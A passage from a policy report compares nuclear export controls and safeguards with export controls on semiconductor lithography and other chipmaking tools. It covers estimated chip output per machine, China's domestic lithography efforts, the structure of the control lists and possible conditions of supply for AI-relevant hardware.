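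A control on modern centrifuges therefore has to stop almost every sale. Suppose a country tries to buy 2,900 of them and suppliers stop 95 per cent of the sales. The 145 machines that get through are enough for a bomb in ten months. The same number of first-generation machines would need 33 years, so an imperfect control on poor machines still delays a programme a great deal. The delay lasts only as long as the country depends on imports. If it also obtains the design, it can build as many machines as its workshops can produce, and the number that suppliers stopped no longer matters much.

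A country that starts from reactor-grade uranium has already done 71 per cent of the work. It needs about 1,400 more units, or 35 machine-years with modern centrifuges, so inspectors have to watch the material as closely as suppliers watch the machines. Analysts measure this risk by "breakout time", the minimum time a state would need to enrich enough uranium for one weapon. For a plant the size of Holdren's, starting with natural uranium, breakout time is about two weeks in principle, though rearranging the plant for the higher level would add to that.

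### How many chips a lithography machine makes

A similar estimate for an EUV machine needs four inputs:

Chips per year = exposures per hour × working hours ÷ exposures per wafer × good chips per wafer

One exposure here means one pass of a whole wafer through the machine. ASML rates its NXE:3800E, a recent EUV model, at 220 wafers an hour. Fabs often use a stronger dose of light than the dose used for the rating, which slows the machine, so the low estimate below uses half the rated speed. A busy machine might spend 5,000 to 6,000 of the year's 8,760 hours exposing wafers. Chipmakers do not publish how many EUV exposures each wafer needs, but industry estimates for the most advanced processes range from about 20 to 25.

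The last input depends on the size of the chip. Nvidia gives an area of 814 square millimetres for its H100, a widely used AI chip. About 63 chips that large fit on a standard wafer 300 millimetres across. Some will have defects, and the estimates assume that 30 to 40 are good enough to sell.

| Input | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Exposures per hour | 110 | 220 |
| Working hours per year | 5,000 | 6,000 |
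| EUV exposures per wafer | 25 | 20 |
| Good chips per wafer | 30 | 40 |
| **Chips per machine per year** | **660,000** | **2,640,000** |

Nvidia's newer products join two such chips, which halves the number of finished processors. The estimate also assumes the rest of the fab keeps pace. A modern chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps, and older machines handle most of them.

Even the low figure is large. Colossus, the Memphis data centre of Elon Musk's AI company xAI, had about 100,000 Nvidia chips when it opened in 2024. One EUV machine could do its part of the work for that many chips in two to eight weeks. Huawei reportedly shipped 800,000 AI processors in all of 2025. An embargo meant to keep a country well behind in AI chips must therefore let through hardly any working EUV machines. It has a good chance of succeeding because the machines are so few and so large. ASML told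 Reuters that it had never sold one to a customer in China.

The same formula gives a much lower figure for immersion DUV machines. ASML's common models process 275 to 330 wafers an hour, according to the American Enterprise Institute. At 275 wafers an hour for 6,000 hours a year, a machine makes 1.65 million exposures. A wafer of advanced chips might need about 100 exposures, counting repeated ones, so that is enough for 16,500 wafers. Fedasiuk and Torres report that as few as 20 per cent of the chips may work in SMIC's most advanced process, or about 13 per wafer at the H100's size. At that yield, one machine could produce a little over 200,000 working chips a year.

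This comparison overstates the EUV machine's advantage, because other machines share the work on its wafers while the immersion machine in the example does all the work on its own. The American Enterprise Institute estimates a smaller handicap in machine hours, with a Chinese fab needing one and a half to two times as much time on immersion machines per wafer as the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC needs with the latest equipment. That estimate does not include the added cost of failed chips.

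Leakage would probably matter less for immersion machines. Fedasiuk and Torres calculate that Chinese firms legally bought about 90 of them in 2024, and put China's total stock of DUV machines at several hundred. A smuggled machine would add less than 1 per cent to that stock. A ban on new sales could therefore still work if a few machines were smuggled in, but it would also achieve less, because China already has enough machines for a substantial AI chip industry. Governments that want to restrict the use of those machines would have to control servicing and parts.

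A bomb needs a fairly definite amount of uranium, for which the agreed figure is 25 kilograms, so officials can calculate how many leaked centrifuges are too many. AI has no agreed equivalent. If a government wants to prevent a rival from training any leading model, a few weeks of one EUV machine's output may be too much. If it only wants to keep a large lead in total computing power, it can accept a good deal more. The supplier states would have to choose between these goals before they could say whether a control was working.

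### China's own lithography machines

China's attempt to build its own lithography machines is the best evidence of how long it takes to copy one. According to Reuters, the EUV prototype in Shenzhen came out of a six-year government effort in which Huawei coordinated companies and research institutes. Its sources said that former ASML engineers had reverse-engineered the company's machines, and that the work would have been nearly impossible without them. In 2019, China began an aggressive campaign to recruit chip experts working abroad, with signing bonuses that started at about $420,000. Export controls on equipment do little to prevent such recruitment. ASML can require its staff to sign non-disclosure agreements, but Reuters found these difficult to enforce across borders, and European privacy law limits the company's ability to track where former employees go.

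By late 2025 the prototype could generate extreme ultraviolet light but had not produced a working chip. The team had failed to match the size of an ASML machine, and the prototype was many times larger. Its main weakness was its optics. The researchers could not obtain mirrors like those from Zeiss, and the substitutes being developed by a state institute in Changchun still needed a lot of refinement.

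The Chinese government is aiming for working chips from the prototype by 2028, but people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic. ASML took 18 years to get from its first prototype, in 2001, to the first commercially available chips from its machines, in 2019. At that pace, the Chinese programme would get there in 2043. It should be faster, because its engineers know that the method works and have old ASML parts to study. Jeff Koch, a former ASML engineer now at the research firm SemiAnalysis, told Reuters that success was technically feasible and "just a question of timeline".

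News from October 2026 suggests that the early dates are optimistic. Richard Yu, who runs Huawei's consumer business, confirmed that China was developing its own EUV lithography, according to WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026). In the same month the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex showed a 15-watt prototype EUV light source, which the company says has 90 per cent Chinese-made components. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, put it three to five years from mass production, with power and long-term stability as the main obstacles. ASML needed about 250 watts before its customers could use EUV machines for volume production, and the light source is only one part of the machine.

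Experts interviewed for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubted that China could build a viable EUV machine within ten years. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, thought that Chinese companies' announcements might partly be meant to persuade the United States and its allies that controls were pointless. Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University added that state-backed projects had to show results and attract further money. Both explanations are reasons to discount the announcements, but they apply less to the Shenzhen prototype, which the government tried to keep secret.

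Immersion DUV is further along. In July 2026 Reuters reported in The Straits Times that Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group, a state-owned company founded in 2023, had begun producing immersion DUV machines. It had absorbed teams from two earlier lithography firms, Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment and Yuliangsheng, an affiliate of a toolmaker that Huawei backs. About five machines were planned for 2026 and 20 for 2027, with the first going to SMIC and other leading Chinese chipmakers. The machines still needed testing and were far from matching ASML's. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) compares the five machines a year with ASML's 130, and finds Chinese toolmakers much stronger in etching and deposition.

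The July news surprised some analysts, and ASML's shares fell by more than 7 per cent in a day. ChinaTechNews contrasted the report with the AI Futures Project's forecast, made a month earlier, that China would not produce immersion machines on a commercial scale until the mid-2030s. The report and the forecast are compatible, because the forecast was about making machines that can run reliably over thousands of wafers, which analysts at JP Morgan Chase noted is very different from making a handful of machines. Still, a fab that has even a few domestic machines is less exposed if ASML stops selling or servicing ASML machines.

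These machines may not be fully domestic. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that the leading Chinese DUV machine used Zeiss lenses, which Zeiss sells only to ASML. If so, China has not yet copied the hardest component of even the older generation of machines, and its output depends on how many lenses it can get from old or diverted equipment. That would make optics a better point of control than the complete machine and add to Germany's leverage.

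ASML shipped its first immersion machines in the mid-2000s, and China reached small-scale production of its own about 20 years later, using foreign lenses. Pakistan copied the centrifuge in less than ten years. Lithography controls therefore delay copying for longer than centrifuge controls did, though both gave the excluded country a strong reason to build its own industry. On present evidence, a supplier agreement on EUV machines could rely on a monopoly into the early 2030s and perhaps for several years beyond, while an agreement on immersion machines would have less time.

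### Computing power as enriched uranium

Comparisons between the two fields usually start with chips rather than the machines that make them. Sastry and colleagues describe two parallel sequences. In one, miners dig up uranium ore, mills turn it into a concentrate called yellowcake, and an enrichment plant raises it to reactor or weapons grade. In the other, a fab turns raw materials into chips, and a developer uses the chips to train a model that falls below or above some level of ability. Each process is long, expensive and difficult, and an outsider might be able to monitor it. They find this encouraging, because governments have managed the risks of enrichment for decades with export controls, inspections, serial numbers and careful accounts of who holds what.

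*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) is by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then headed the data company Scale AI. It compares AI chips to uranium on strategic grounds. It argues that uranium became central to nuclear power politics because states that secured it could negotiate treaties and limit the spread of weapons, and that AI chips are now similarly important. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think all states share an interest in keeping the chips away from terrorists and small pariah states. They propose "compute security", modelled on controls on nuclear material, which means knowing reliably where high-end chips are and preventing smuggling.

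Their argument supports controls on chips better than controls on chipmaking tools. Terrorist groups and most pariah states are not going to build a fab. If they use AI chips, they will either smuggle in finished ones or rent access to someone else's. Controls on lithography machines restrain only countries with a serious chip industry of their own, at present mainly China.

Sastry and colleagues also note a flaw in their own analogy. Uranium is the material an enrichment plant processes, whereas chips are the equipment that does the processing in a data centre. A single chip is therefore more like a centrifuge, and a data centre is like an enrichment plant. If that is right, a lithography machine corresponds to the industrial equipment that makes centrifuge parts. The NSG does control some equipment of that kind, but under its dual-use rules, which are looser than those for centrifuges.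 On this reading, the analogy doesn't support applying the strictest nuclear conditions to lithography machines, because they are one step further from the danger than centrifuges are.

The most serious limit on controlling lithography machines is that model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, can be copied, and anyone who obtains a copy can skip the training. Nuclear technology has no real parallel. Bomb designs are also easy to copy, but historically they have rarely been enough, since a country with a perfect design still has to produce the uranium or plutonium. Hendrycks and his co-authors separately propose "information security" to protect the weights of the most advanced models. A supplier of lithography machines cannot stop weights from being copied, but its controls can limit a country's ability to train its next model and the number of copies of a model it can run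 at once.

Better algorithms cause the same problem more slowly. A stock of chips that is harmless today may be enough for something dangerous later, whereas the 4,800 units of work in the uranium calculation follow from physics and will not change. Sastry and colleagues conclude that limits on computing power may affect when an ability spreads, and to whom, more than whether it spreads. They suggest using the delay to prepare defences. As algorithms improve, a threshold for chipmaking tools would need regular revision, probably to cover older machines, which have the largest number of ordinary customers.

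The remaining difficulty is working out what an item will be used for. Someone who knows how far a country has enriched its uranium can guess its purpose fairly well, because power reactors do not need uranium enriched to 90 per cent. A powerful AI model has far more possible uses, and the chips that train it look the same whether it will design medicines or attack computer networks. Most chips never train a large model, so Sastry and colleagues want governments to leave small-scale AI computing and ordinary chips alone. That is feasible for chips because they differ visibly in performance, but much harder for immersion DUV machines, because the same machine can make ordinary chips one week and AI chips the next.

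## Control lists: the nuclear trigger list and a possible list for chipmaking tools

The Nuclear Suppliers Group describes the items it controls in two lists, so that exporters and customs officers can recognise them. The trigger list covers items made for nuclear use, and the dual-use list covers industrial goods that could also help a weapons programme. Buyers have to accept much heavier conditions for items on the trigger list, so a proposal to copy the nuclear system for chipmaking tools has to start by establishing which list the tools resemble.

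### What is on the trigger list

The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Nuclear Transfers* (2023) set out the trigger list in two annexes. Annex A names the broad categories. The first is nuclear material, meaning uranium, thorium and plutonium. The rest are:

- reactors and their main components
- heavy water and very pure graphite for reactors
- plants that reprocess spent fuel
- plants that make new fuel
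- plants that separate isotopes, including enrichment plants
- plants that produce heavy water
- plants that convert uranium and plutonium from one chemical form to another

Equipment belongs on the trigger list if it is "especially designed or prepared" to process, use or produce special fissionable material, which means plutonium and enriched uranium. The quoted phrase comes from Article III.2 of the NPT, and the word "prepared" brings in ordinary equipment that a firm has adapted for nuclear work. The buyer's intentions do not matter at this stage, so the list includes centrifuges that will only make reactor fuel and leaves out general-purpose pumps that a weapons programme wants.

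The Zangger Committee, which keeps a similar list, applied the test strictly in November 2025. According to the IAEA's *Communication dated 13 November 2025 received from the Permanent Mission of Denmark* (2025), the committee deleted its entry for infrared absorption analysers. Heavy water plants use these instruments, but manufacturers do not design them especially for that work.

Annex B describes the items in each category in more detail. For reactors, it draws a boundary around everything inside or directly attached to the reactor vessel, the equipment that controls the power level, and the parts that hold or touch the main coolant. It then names ten kinds of component within that boundary, such as control rods and coolant pumps, and lets governments apply the guidelines to other components inside it. The Nuclear Suppliers Group calls the trigger list "illustrative" for this reason.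 A reactor part may therefore be controlled even if no entry mentions it.

Some entries set numerical thresholds. Graphite is on the list if it has a density above 1.50 grams per cubic centimetre and less than five parts per million of boron or equivalent impurities, which absorb neutrons. Because other industries also buy such graphite, the exporting government has to decide whether it is for a reactor. If it is not, the trigger list does not apply. Heavy water is treated the same way. Of the items on the trigger list, these two materials are the most like a chipmaking tool with many ordinary customers, because the control depends on both a technical description and a judgement about use.

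Parts have been harder to define. Under a general note to the list, suppliers should not defeat the controls by selling equipment piece by piece. Governments also promise in the note to "continue to seek a workable definition for component parts", but they still had not found one in 2023.

### From a listing to an inspection

A firm whose product matches an entry must apply for a licence. Its government checks that the buyer's country has an IAEA safeguards agreement in force covering all nuclear material in its peaceful activities. The government also obtains a formal promise from the buyer's government that the item will not contribute to a nuclear explosive device, and undertakings on physical protection and resale. It must also be satisfied that the sale will not help anyone obtain nuclear weapons. Once the equipment is running, IAEA inspectors account for the material that passes through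 it.

The list also helps inspectors. *The Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2025), a briefing from the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, explains that Annex B was the basis for the list of exports that states must report under the Additional Protocol. Inspectors can therefore learn from an exporting state about equipment that a buyer has failed to declare.

### The dual-use list and the catch-all rule

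The trigger list could not stop a country from buying ordinary machine tools and strong metals to make its own centrifuges, as Iraq had tried to do. The Zangger Committee could not fill the gap either, because dual-use items are by definition not designed especially for nuclear work. In 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group therefore adopted a second set of guidelines with its own list. The first version had about 65 items and took effect on 1 January 1993, according to *Export control over nuclear and other radioactive material*, a guide from VERTIC, a London organisation that works on treaty verification.

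The dual-use list has six categories, according to the Nuclear Suppliers Group: industrial equipment, materials, isotope separation equipment, heavy water equipment, instruments for developing nuclear explosives, and components for those explosives. The isotope separation and heavy water categories cover only items that the trigger list leaves out. The last two categories cover items for building a bomb, which the trigger list does not cover.

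Entries on the dual-use list are much more exact, because they affect firms that may never have thought of themselves as part of the nuclear trade. A typical entry is maraging steel, a very strong alloy that aircraft makers use and that also suits centrifuge rotors. The list covers it only if it can reach a tensile strength of 1,950 megapascals. A finished rotor tube made from the same steel is on the trigger list, since it has no other purpose. The Nuclear Suppliers Group describes the dual-use list as "definitive", so steel just below the limit is not on it.

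Buyers can easily evade an exact list by choosing something slightly below a limit, or something the experts overlooked. In 2004 the group added a catch-all rule, under which members agreed to give themselves the legal power to control unlisted items that are, or may be, intended for a nuclear weapons programme. A government may tell a firm that a particular order needs a licence, or the firm may have to tell the government if it knows the buyer plans such a use. The rule covers goods that no list could sensibly name, but it works only when somebody has information about the buyer.

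### How experts revise the lists

Both lists need regular changes as technology develops. Between 2010 and 2013, technical experts from the member governments reviewed every entry, and the group adopted 54 amendments. It also created a permanent Technical Experts Group, which meets when members refer a question to it. These experts consider whether a limit is obsolete, whether to remove an entry, and whether to add one for a new technology. Any change requires unanimous consent.

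Members publish agreed changes on the group's website after their annual meeting, and the IAEA issues a consolidated text every three years. The current versions are INFCIRC/254/Rev.15/Part 1 for the trigger list and INFCIRC/254/Rev.13/Part 2 for the dual-use list, according to the group's presentation at the 2026 NPT review conference (Nuclear Suppliers Group, 2026). The IAEA published both on 21 April 2026. The changes are usually small. In 2025, for example, the group adjusted the temperature range in its entry for turboexpanders, machines that chill a gas by letting it expand, and added helium to the gases covered. Members released tables explaining the reason for each change with *NSG Part 1 & 2 Control Lists Updated* (Nuclear Suppliers Group, 2023).

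A new entry has no effect on exporters until governments put it into national law, and each government may act on the yearly changes or wait for the IAEA's text. *Export Regulations Revised to Reflect Nuclear Group Changes*, a notice from the American trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, describes a single US rule that adopted changes from both June 2019 and June 2022, so the earlier changes had waited at least three years. Such a delay may be tolerable for centrifuges, whose basic design is decades old, but a chipmaker can introduce a new generation of chips in that time.

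### Lithography limits in American, Dutch and Japanese rules

The United States, the Netherlands and Japan each have their own list of chipmaking tools, and they coordinated some of the main limits. For lithography, the lists rely on three measurements: the wavelength of the light, the smallest feature the machine can print, and how precisely it can place one pattern on top of another.

EUV machines are simple to describe. Their light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, and the standard entry covers any machine of this type with a wavelength shorter than 193 nanometres. DUV machines for advanced chips use light of exactly 193 nanometres, so officials need another way to separate the better ones from the rest. They use a formula for the smallest feature:

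Smallest feature = wavelength × K ÷ numerical aperture

Numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. It is at most about 0.93 for a dry machine and 1.35 for one with water under the lens. K measures how close the printing process comes to the physical limit, and a lower K means finer printing.

The Wassenaar Arrangement's list sets the limit at 45 nanometres and K at 0.35. For an immersion machine, the formula gives 193 × 0.35 ÷ 1.35, or 50 nanometres, which is above the limit, so the machine is not controlled. In October 2023 the United States kept the 45-nanometre limit but reduced K to 0.25, the theoretical minimum for a single exposure. This change brought immersion machines under US control, because the result for the same machine fell to 36 nanometres. The best dry machine, at 52 nanometres, is still not covered.

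The third measurement, overlay, narrows the class again. It is a machine's error in aligning a new pattern with one it has already printed on the wafer. A Dutch regulation that took effect in September 2023 covered immersion machines with an overlay of 1.50 nanometres or less, including ASML's NXT:2000i and its successors. ASML rated the older NXT:1980Di at 1.6 nanometres, so the regulation did not cover it.

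The American rule went further, covering machines with an overlay of up to 2.4 nanometres. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) also removed the usual minimum for American content in these older machines, so a Dutch machine with even one relevant American part could need an American licence if it was going to an advanced Chinese fab. In September 2024 the Netherlands began requiring its own licences for the older machines. The American Enterprise Institute argues that Chinese firms stockpiled equipment before these controls tightened.

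Japan's list, in force since July 2023, added 23 types of equipment, including tools for lithography, etching, deposition, cleaning and inspection. The Dutch and Japanese rules do not name China. Dutch firms need a licence to send a listed machine anywhere outside the European Union, and Japan makes licensing easier for a group of trusted countries. American rules, by contrast, set special requirements for China, Macau and countries under a US arms embargo.

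Europe has also begun to extend such controls beyond a single country. The University of Liège (2025) reports that in November 2025 the EU added items to its dual-use list, including chipmaking equipment, that EU members had endorsed but the international supplier groups could not approve unanimously. Governments that cannot get a tool onto the Wassenaar list can therefore still agree on a common description of it elsewhere.

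### Other tools, parts and servicing

Most chipmaking tools have no single measurement comparable to wavelength, so American officials describe the step that a tool performs. Their first list, in October 2022, named 11 types of equipment. *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, described these types as useful only for advanced chips.

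Firms in the industry disagreed, and some of their objections proved right. One entry covered equipment that could deposit a cobalt layer up to 10 nanometres thick on copper or cobalt wiring. A commenter pointed out that chipmakers had used such tools for more than a decade to make much older 65-nanometre chips, and the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped the entry. Another entry covered equipment "capable of" filling tiny gaps with cobalt or tungsten. Chipmakers had been depositing tungsten this way for over twenty years, and officials rewrote the entry to cover equipment "designed for" a more specific process.

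That second change moved the American list closer to the nuclear test. A control based on what a tool was designed for, rather than what it can do, restricts less ordinary trade but leaves more room for someone to adapt the tool for misuse.

American licensing rules for parts depend on where the parts are going. A listed component needs a licence if a Chinese toolmaker will use it to build certain chipmaking machines. BIS does not apply that rule to spare parts for machines already working in a fab, but a separate rule requires a licence for those parts if the fab makes advanced chips. A supplier may therefore need a licence to ship a replacement valve to one fab but not to another.

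Servicing involves people and knowledge as well as parts. American rules restrict what US citizens and firms may do to support advanced chip production in China, even when they handle no American goods. Dutch and Japanese controls on such support are weaker, which is why the American Enterprise Institute has called for ASML to stop maintaining its more capable machines in China.

The nuclear guidelines apply as much scrutiny to "technology" for a listed item as to the item itself, so far as national law allows. Technology includes training and advice needed for the item's "use", which the Nuclear Suppliers Group defines as operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul "or" refurbishing, so advice on maintenance alone is covered. The general American definition of "use" is narrower. It lists the same six activities but joins them with "and", which BIS interprets to mean that technology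 must cover all six. A list of chipmaking tools that adopted the nuclear definition would cover maintenance knowledge without a special rule.

### Controls based on the fab

A long list of tools makes old and new chips equally well, and CSIS calls these "node-agnostic". (A node is a generation of chip technology.) The United States controls many of them according to the fab that will receive them. The rule of 2022 defined an advanced fab as one that makes any of the following:

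| Type of chip | American threshold, October 2022 |
|---|---|
| Logic (processors) | 16 or 14 nanometres and below, or with advanced transistor designs |
| DRAM (short-term memory) | 18 nanometres and below |
| NAND (long-term memory) | 128 layers or more |

CSIS gives the example of SMIC, which in early 2023 had some fabs making 14-nanometre chips and others making 28-nanometre chips. An American firm could not expect a licence to sell any tool to the 14-nanometre fabs. It could still sell tools to the 28-nanometre fabs, except the types listed as advanced.

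This American rule is a form of catch-all, but it applies to a major part of the tool trade, whereas the nuclear catch-all is meant for unusual cases. Exporters have to find out what each customer makes, and two firms can reach different conclusions about the same fab. Several firms asked the Bureau of Industry and Security to publish a full list of advanced fabs. It replied that it would keep adding names to the Entity List, but that exporters would still have to check customers who were not on it.

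A commenter also warned that Chinese fabs might resell whole production lines to military suppliers. BIS pointed to its existing rules on transfers within China and to the toolmakers' employees, who often help run the machines on site. In December 2024, BIS relied less on what the buyer said about itself and added controls on some node-agnostic tools, according to the American Enterprise Institute.

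### Multi-patterning

Limits on lithography machines are hard to set mainly because of multi-patterning, a technique that lets a fab use an immersion machine to make finer patterns than the machine can print in one exposure.

In a single exposure, an immersion machine can print parallel lines about 80 nanometres apart, measured from centre to centre. To make lines 40 nanometres apart, the fab prints every second line and etches those lines into a layer on the wafer. It then applies new resist, shifts the pattern sideways by 40 nanometres, and prints the missing lines in the gaps. If the second set is a few nanometres off, some lines will be too close together and the chip may fail. This is why the Dutch and American limits include overlay.

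Another version depends less on the lithography machine. The fab prints one set of lines, and a deposition tool coats their sides with a thin film. An etching tool then removes the original lines, leaving two narrow walls of film in place of each one. The thickness of the film sets the spacing. Repeating the process gives four walls for each printed line, about 20 nanometres apart. An overlay limit does less to prevent this method, although the fab still needs accurate exposures to trim the walls into circuits.

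The name of the "7-nanometre" generation makes SMIC's result sound more surprising than it is, because no important feature of these chips is 7 nanometres wide. TSMC, the world's leading chipmaker, made its first chips of that generation in 2018 with immersion machines alone, before it introduced EUV. SMIC later followed the same route.

The drawback is cost. The American Enterprise Institute reports that a fab has to double or quadruple the exposures for about a dozen of the most detailed layers. It cites an estimate that SMIC's 5-nanometre process costs 40 to 50 per cent more than TSMC's. A commercial fab with access to EUV would have little reason to pay that much, but a state that wants its own supply of AI chips may be willing to.

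Fedasiuk and Torres want governments to control lithography machines based on what they can produce after upgrades, using measurements such as aperture and overlay, and to give less weight to the buyer's stated purpose. Officials would then not have to prove that anyone intended to misuse a machine. Existing rules already do some of this by limiting overlay, but a lower threshold would cover more of the machines that could make advanced chips. It would also affect many more ordinary buyers, although Fedasiuk and Torres say it would exempt machines unsuitable for advanced chips.

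Upgrades make any fixed limit less reliable, because a list that records only a machine's performance on delivery will miss later changes. According to the American Enterprise Institute, the American rule of December 2024 also restricted software that could reconfigure DUV machines for multi-patterning, and Chinese engineers have reportedly continued to develop their own. SMIC has also been testing an immersion machine originally designed for 28-nanometre chips to make 7-nanometre ones.

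### The nuclear test applied to four items

To apply the trigger list's test to chipmaking, suppliers would first have to choose an equivalent of special fissionable material. If they chose AI chips, the list would cover only items especially designed or prepared to make those chips. Choosing advanced chips in general would bring in more items.

| Item | Designed especially for AI chips? | Designed especially for advanced chips? | Closest nuclear treatment |
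|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machine | No | Yes | Trigger list, but only under the broader test |
| Immersion DUV machine | No | No | Dual-use list |
| Etching tool | No | A few models | Dual-use list, with narrow entries |
| Lens or light source | No | Some, if made for EUV | Depends on the machine it is for |

An EUV machine comes closest to passing, since only fabs that make advanced chips have a reason to buy one. But the machine prints phone processors and memory chips as well as AI chips, and its design doesn't favour any of them. It is comparable to a centrifuge only if suppliers are willing to treat every advanced chip as sensitive.

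Immersion machines meet neither definition because they make a wide range of chips. They could still go on a dual-use list, since multi-patterning makes them significant and suppliers can control them. That control will become harder as Chinese production grows. The nuclear rule for graphite would suit these machines fairly well. A technical description would identify the machine, and a separate decision would be made about its use.

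Most etching tools are harder to control. Fabs need them for nearly every layer of nearly every chip, American and Japanese firms compete to sell them, and Chinese toolmakers are stronger in etching than in lithography. A useful entry therefore has to be narrow. One American entry covers tools that remove silicon-germanium at least 100 times as fast as they remove silicon. Fabs need such tools to make the newest type of transistor, so the entry may pass the test for advanced chips. Ordinary etching tools do not pass it, even though multi-patterning depends on them.

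Components would vary most in how they are classified. Zeiss makes the mirrors in an EUV machine only for that machine, so they would qualify for the trigger list if the machine did. The lens in an immersion machine is equally specialised, but would be a dual-use item because the machine is. Light sources are harder to classify. Cymer, an American company, makes them especially for lithography, but the laser that hits the tin in an EUV machine comes from the German firm Trumpf, which also sells industrial lasers for cutting metal. Suppliers would have to decide at what point a modified industrial laser becomes a lithography component. The nuclear suppliers have not settled a similar question about component parts.

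None of the four is made only for AI. That alone would not keep them off a trigger list, because centrifuges also have a peaceful use. The greater difficulty is that their output is varied and common. Enriched uranium is held almost entirely within a small, specialised industry, and inspectors can account for it by weight, whereas advanced chips go into hundreds of millions of phones. Suppliers could choose the broader test and put EUV machines and their dedicated parts on a short trigger list, but they would then have to exempt most of what those machines make. For the remaining tools, the dual-use list is clearly the better model.

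### The duties that come with a dual-use list

A dual-use listing requires much less of the buyer. VCDNP explains that the nuclear dual-use guidelines give governments criteria for judging the risk of misuse, but do not set the conditions of supply that apply to the trigger list. Before approving a sale, a government considers whether the stated use makes sense, whether the buyer has a record of secret purchases, and whether the buyer's country has effective export controls. It also asks for a statement of where and how the buyer will use the item, and a promise not to use it for nuclear explosives or for nuclear work outside safeguards. The buyer's country does not have to accept inspection of all its nuclear activities for the buyer to receive a dual-use item such as a machine tool.

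On that model, governments would have to license listed chipmaking tools, check the customer and the fab, and refuse sales that were too risky. They could ask for a promise about how a machine would be used and for notice before a fab moved or resold it. The list itself would give them no basis for demanding inspections of a country's data centres or AI companies. A government could still impose stricter terms on its own, as the nuclear guidelines expressly allow, but other suppliers would not have agreed to require them.

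Even these lighter duties depend on knowing what counts as misuse. The nuclear criteria refer to a short list of dangers, all nuclear. The Bureau of Industry and Security gives much wider reasons for its controls on chipmaking tools, including military modernisation, weapons of mass destruction, mass surveillance and advanced AI. A Dutch or Japanese official who shares only some of these concerns could apply the same list to the same fab and reach a different decision. Supplier governments would therefore need to agree on which uses to prevent as well as which machines to control.

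## Conditions of supply: full-scope safeguards and what a chip version would require

Once an item is on the trigger list, the supplier's government has to decide what conditions the buyer must meet. Part 1 of the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines sets the minimum terms for sales to non-nuclear-weapon states. Most members also import nuclear goods, and the group says they have to give the same assurances as non-members.

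### What the buyer's government promises

The first promise rules out any use that would result in a nuclear explosive device. It has to come from the buyer's government, because a power company cannot guarantee what its government might later do with the reactor.

The second condition is that the buyer must already have a safeguards agreement in force with the IAEA, covering all the nuclear material in its present and future peaceful activities. However, a state that leaves the NPT, as North Korea announced it was doing in 2003, also ends the safeguards agreement that the treaty required, and it keeps whatever it has imported.

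The group began to deal with this problem in 2005. Under the current Nuclear Suppliers Group guidelines, a buyer promises that if its main safeguards agreement ends, it will accept a narrower one covering everything it got from the supplier and everything it made with those goods. If the IAEA can no longer apply safeguards at all, the supplier and the buyer should work out their own verification. A buyer that refuses must let the supplier take the goods back. Taking back a reactor that has run for ten years seems impractical, but the clause at least gives the supplier a clear ground for cutting off fuel and parts.

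The third condition is physical protection. The two governments agree on how well the buyer will guard its nuclear material and plants, following IAEA recommendations, and on who is responsible for the goods in transit.

The last promise is that the buyer will resell the goods only to recipients who give the same assurances it gave. This also applies to listed items that the buyer makes with imported equipment or know-how, so a country that learns from a foreign supplier how to build reactors must require the same assurances when it exports its own. The original supplier must also consent to each resale of the most sensitive goods, which include enrichment and reprocessing equipment, heavy water and material usable in weapons.

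The guidelines allow some exceptions. A supplier may sell to a country without full-scope safeguards if an existing plant needs the goods to run safely and the plant is under safeguards. Contracts from before 3 April 1992 may go ahead on older terms, with safeguards on the supplied items only. In 2008 the group also made an exception for India.

If a buyer breaks its commitments, suppliers consult one another and consider suspending deliveries during the consultations. When the IAEA's board finds that a country has not complied with its safeguards obligations, the suppliers hold an extraordinary meeting within a month to compare their policies and decide on a response. Each government, or the UN Security Council, still decides whether to stop supplies.

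### The supplier's own judgement

A government planning to cheat could accept all of these conditions. Iraq had joined the NPT and accepted full-scope safeguards years before inspectors uncovered its weapons programme in 1991.

In 1994 the Nuclear Suppliers Group added a duty for suppliers called the non-proliferation principle. A government should approve a sale only when it is satisfied that the goods will not contribute to the spread of nuclear weapons, even if the buyer meets every other condition. The group says the principle is meant for rare but important cases in which membership of the NPT does not guarantee that a state shares the treaty's aims or will keep to it. It adds that suppliers have refused few NPT members, and that almost all refusals have concerned states with nuclear programmes outside safeguards.

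The principle requires nothing from the buyer, so it can work where there is no treaty and no inspector. But it requires good intelligence, since a government with no information about a buyer has little reason to be dissatisfied. It is also open to abuse, because an official could refuse a sale for commercial or political reasons and cite proliferation, and the buyer would have nowhere to appeal.

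### Enrichment and reprocessing after 2011

The loose rule of 1978, which asked suppliers of enrichment and reprocessing plants only to "exercise restraint", still stood in the IAEA's *Communications Received from Certain Member States Regarding Guidelines for the Export* (2003). The members kept returning to the subject and in 2011 finally agreed on criteria, which the IAEA (2011) published that July. A buyer now has to meet all of these:

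- It belongs to the NPT and fully complies with it.
- The IAEA has not reported it for a serious breach of safeguards that remains unresolved.
- It follows the group's guidelines and has told the Security Council that it has effective export controls.
- It has an agreement with the supplier's government that covers non-explosive use, resale, and safeguards that never expire.
- It has promised the supplier an agreed standard of physical protection.
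- It has committed itself to IAEA safety standards and the main safety conventions.

The buyer also needs an Additional Protocol in force or, until then, a regional system of material accounting approved by the IAEA's board. That alternative suits Argentina and Brazil, which inspect each other's nuclear plants through a joint agency.

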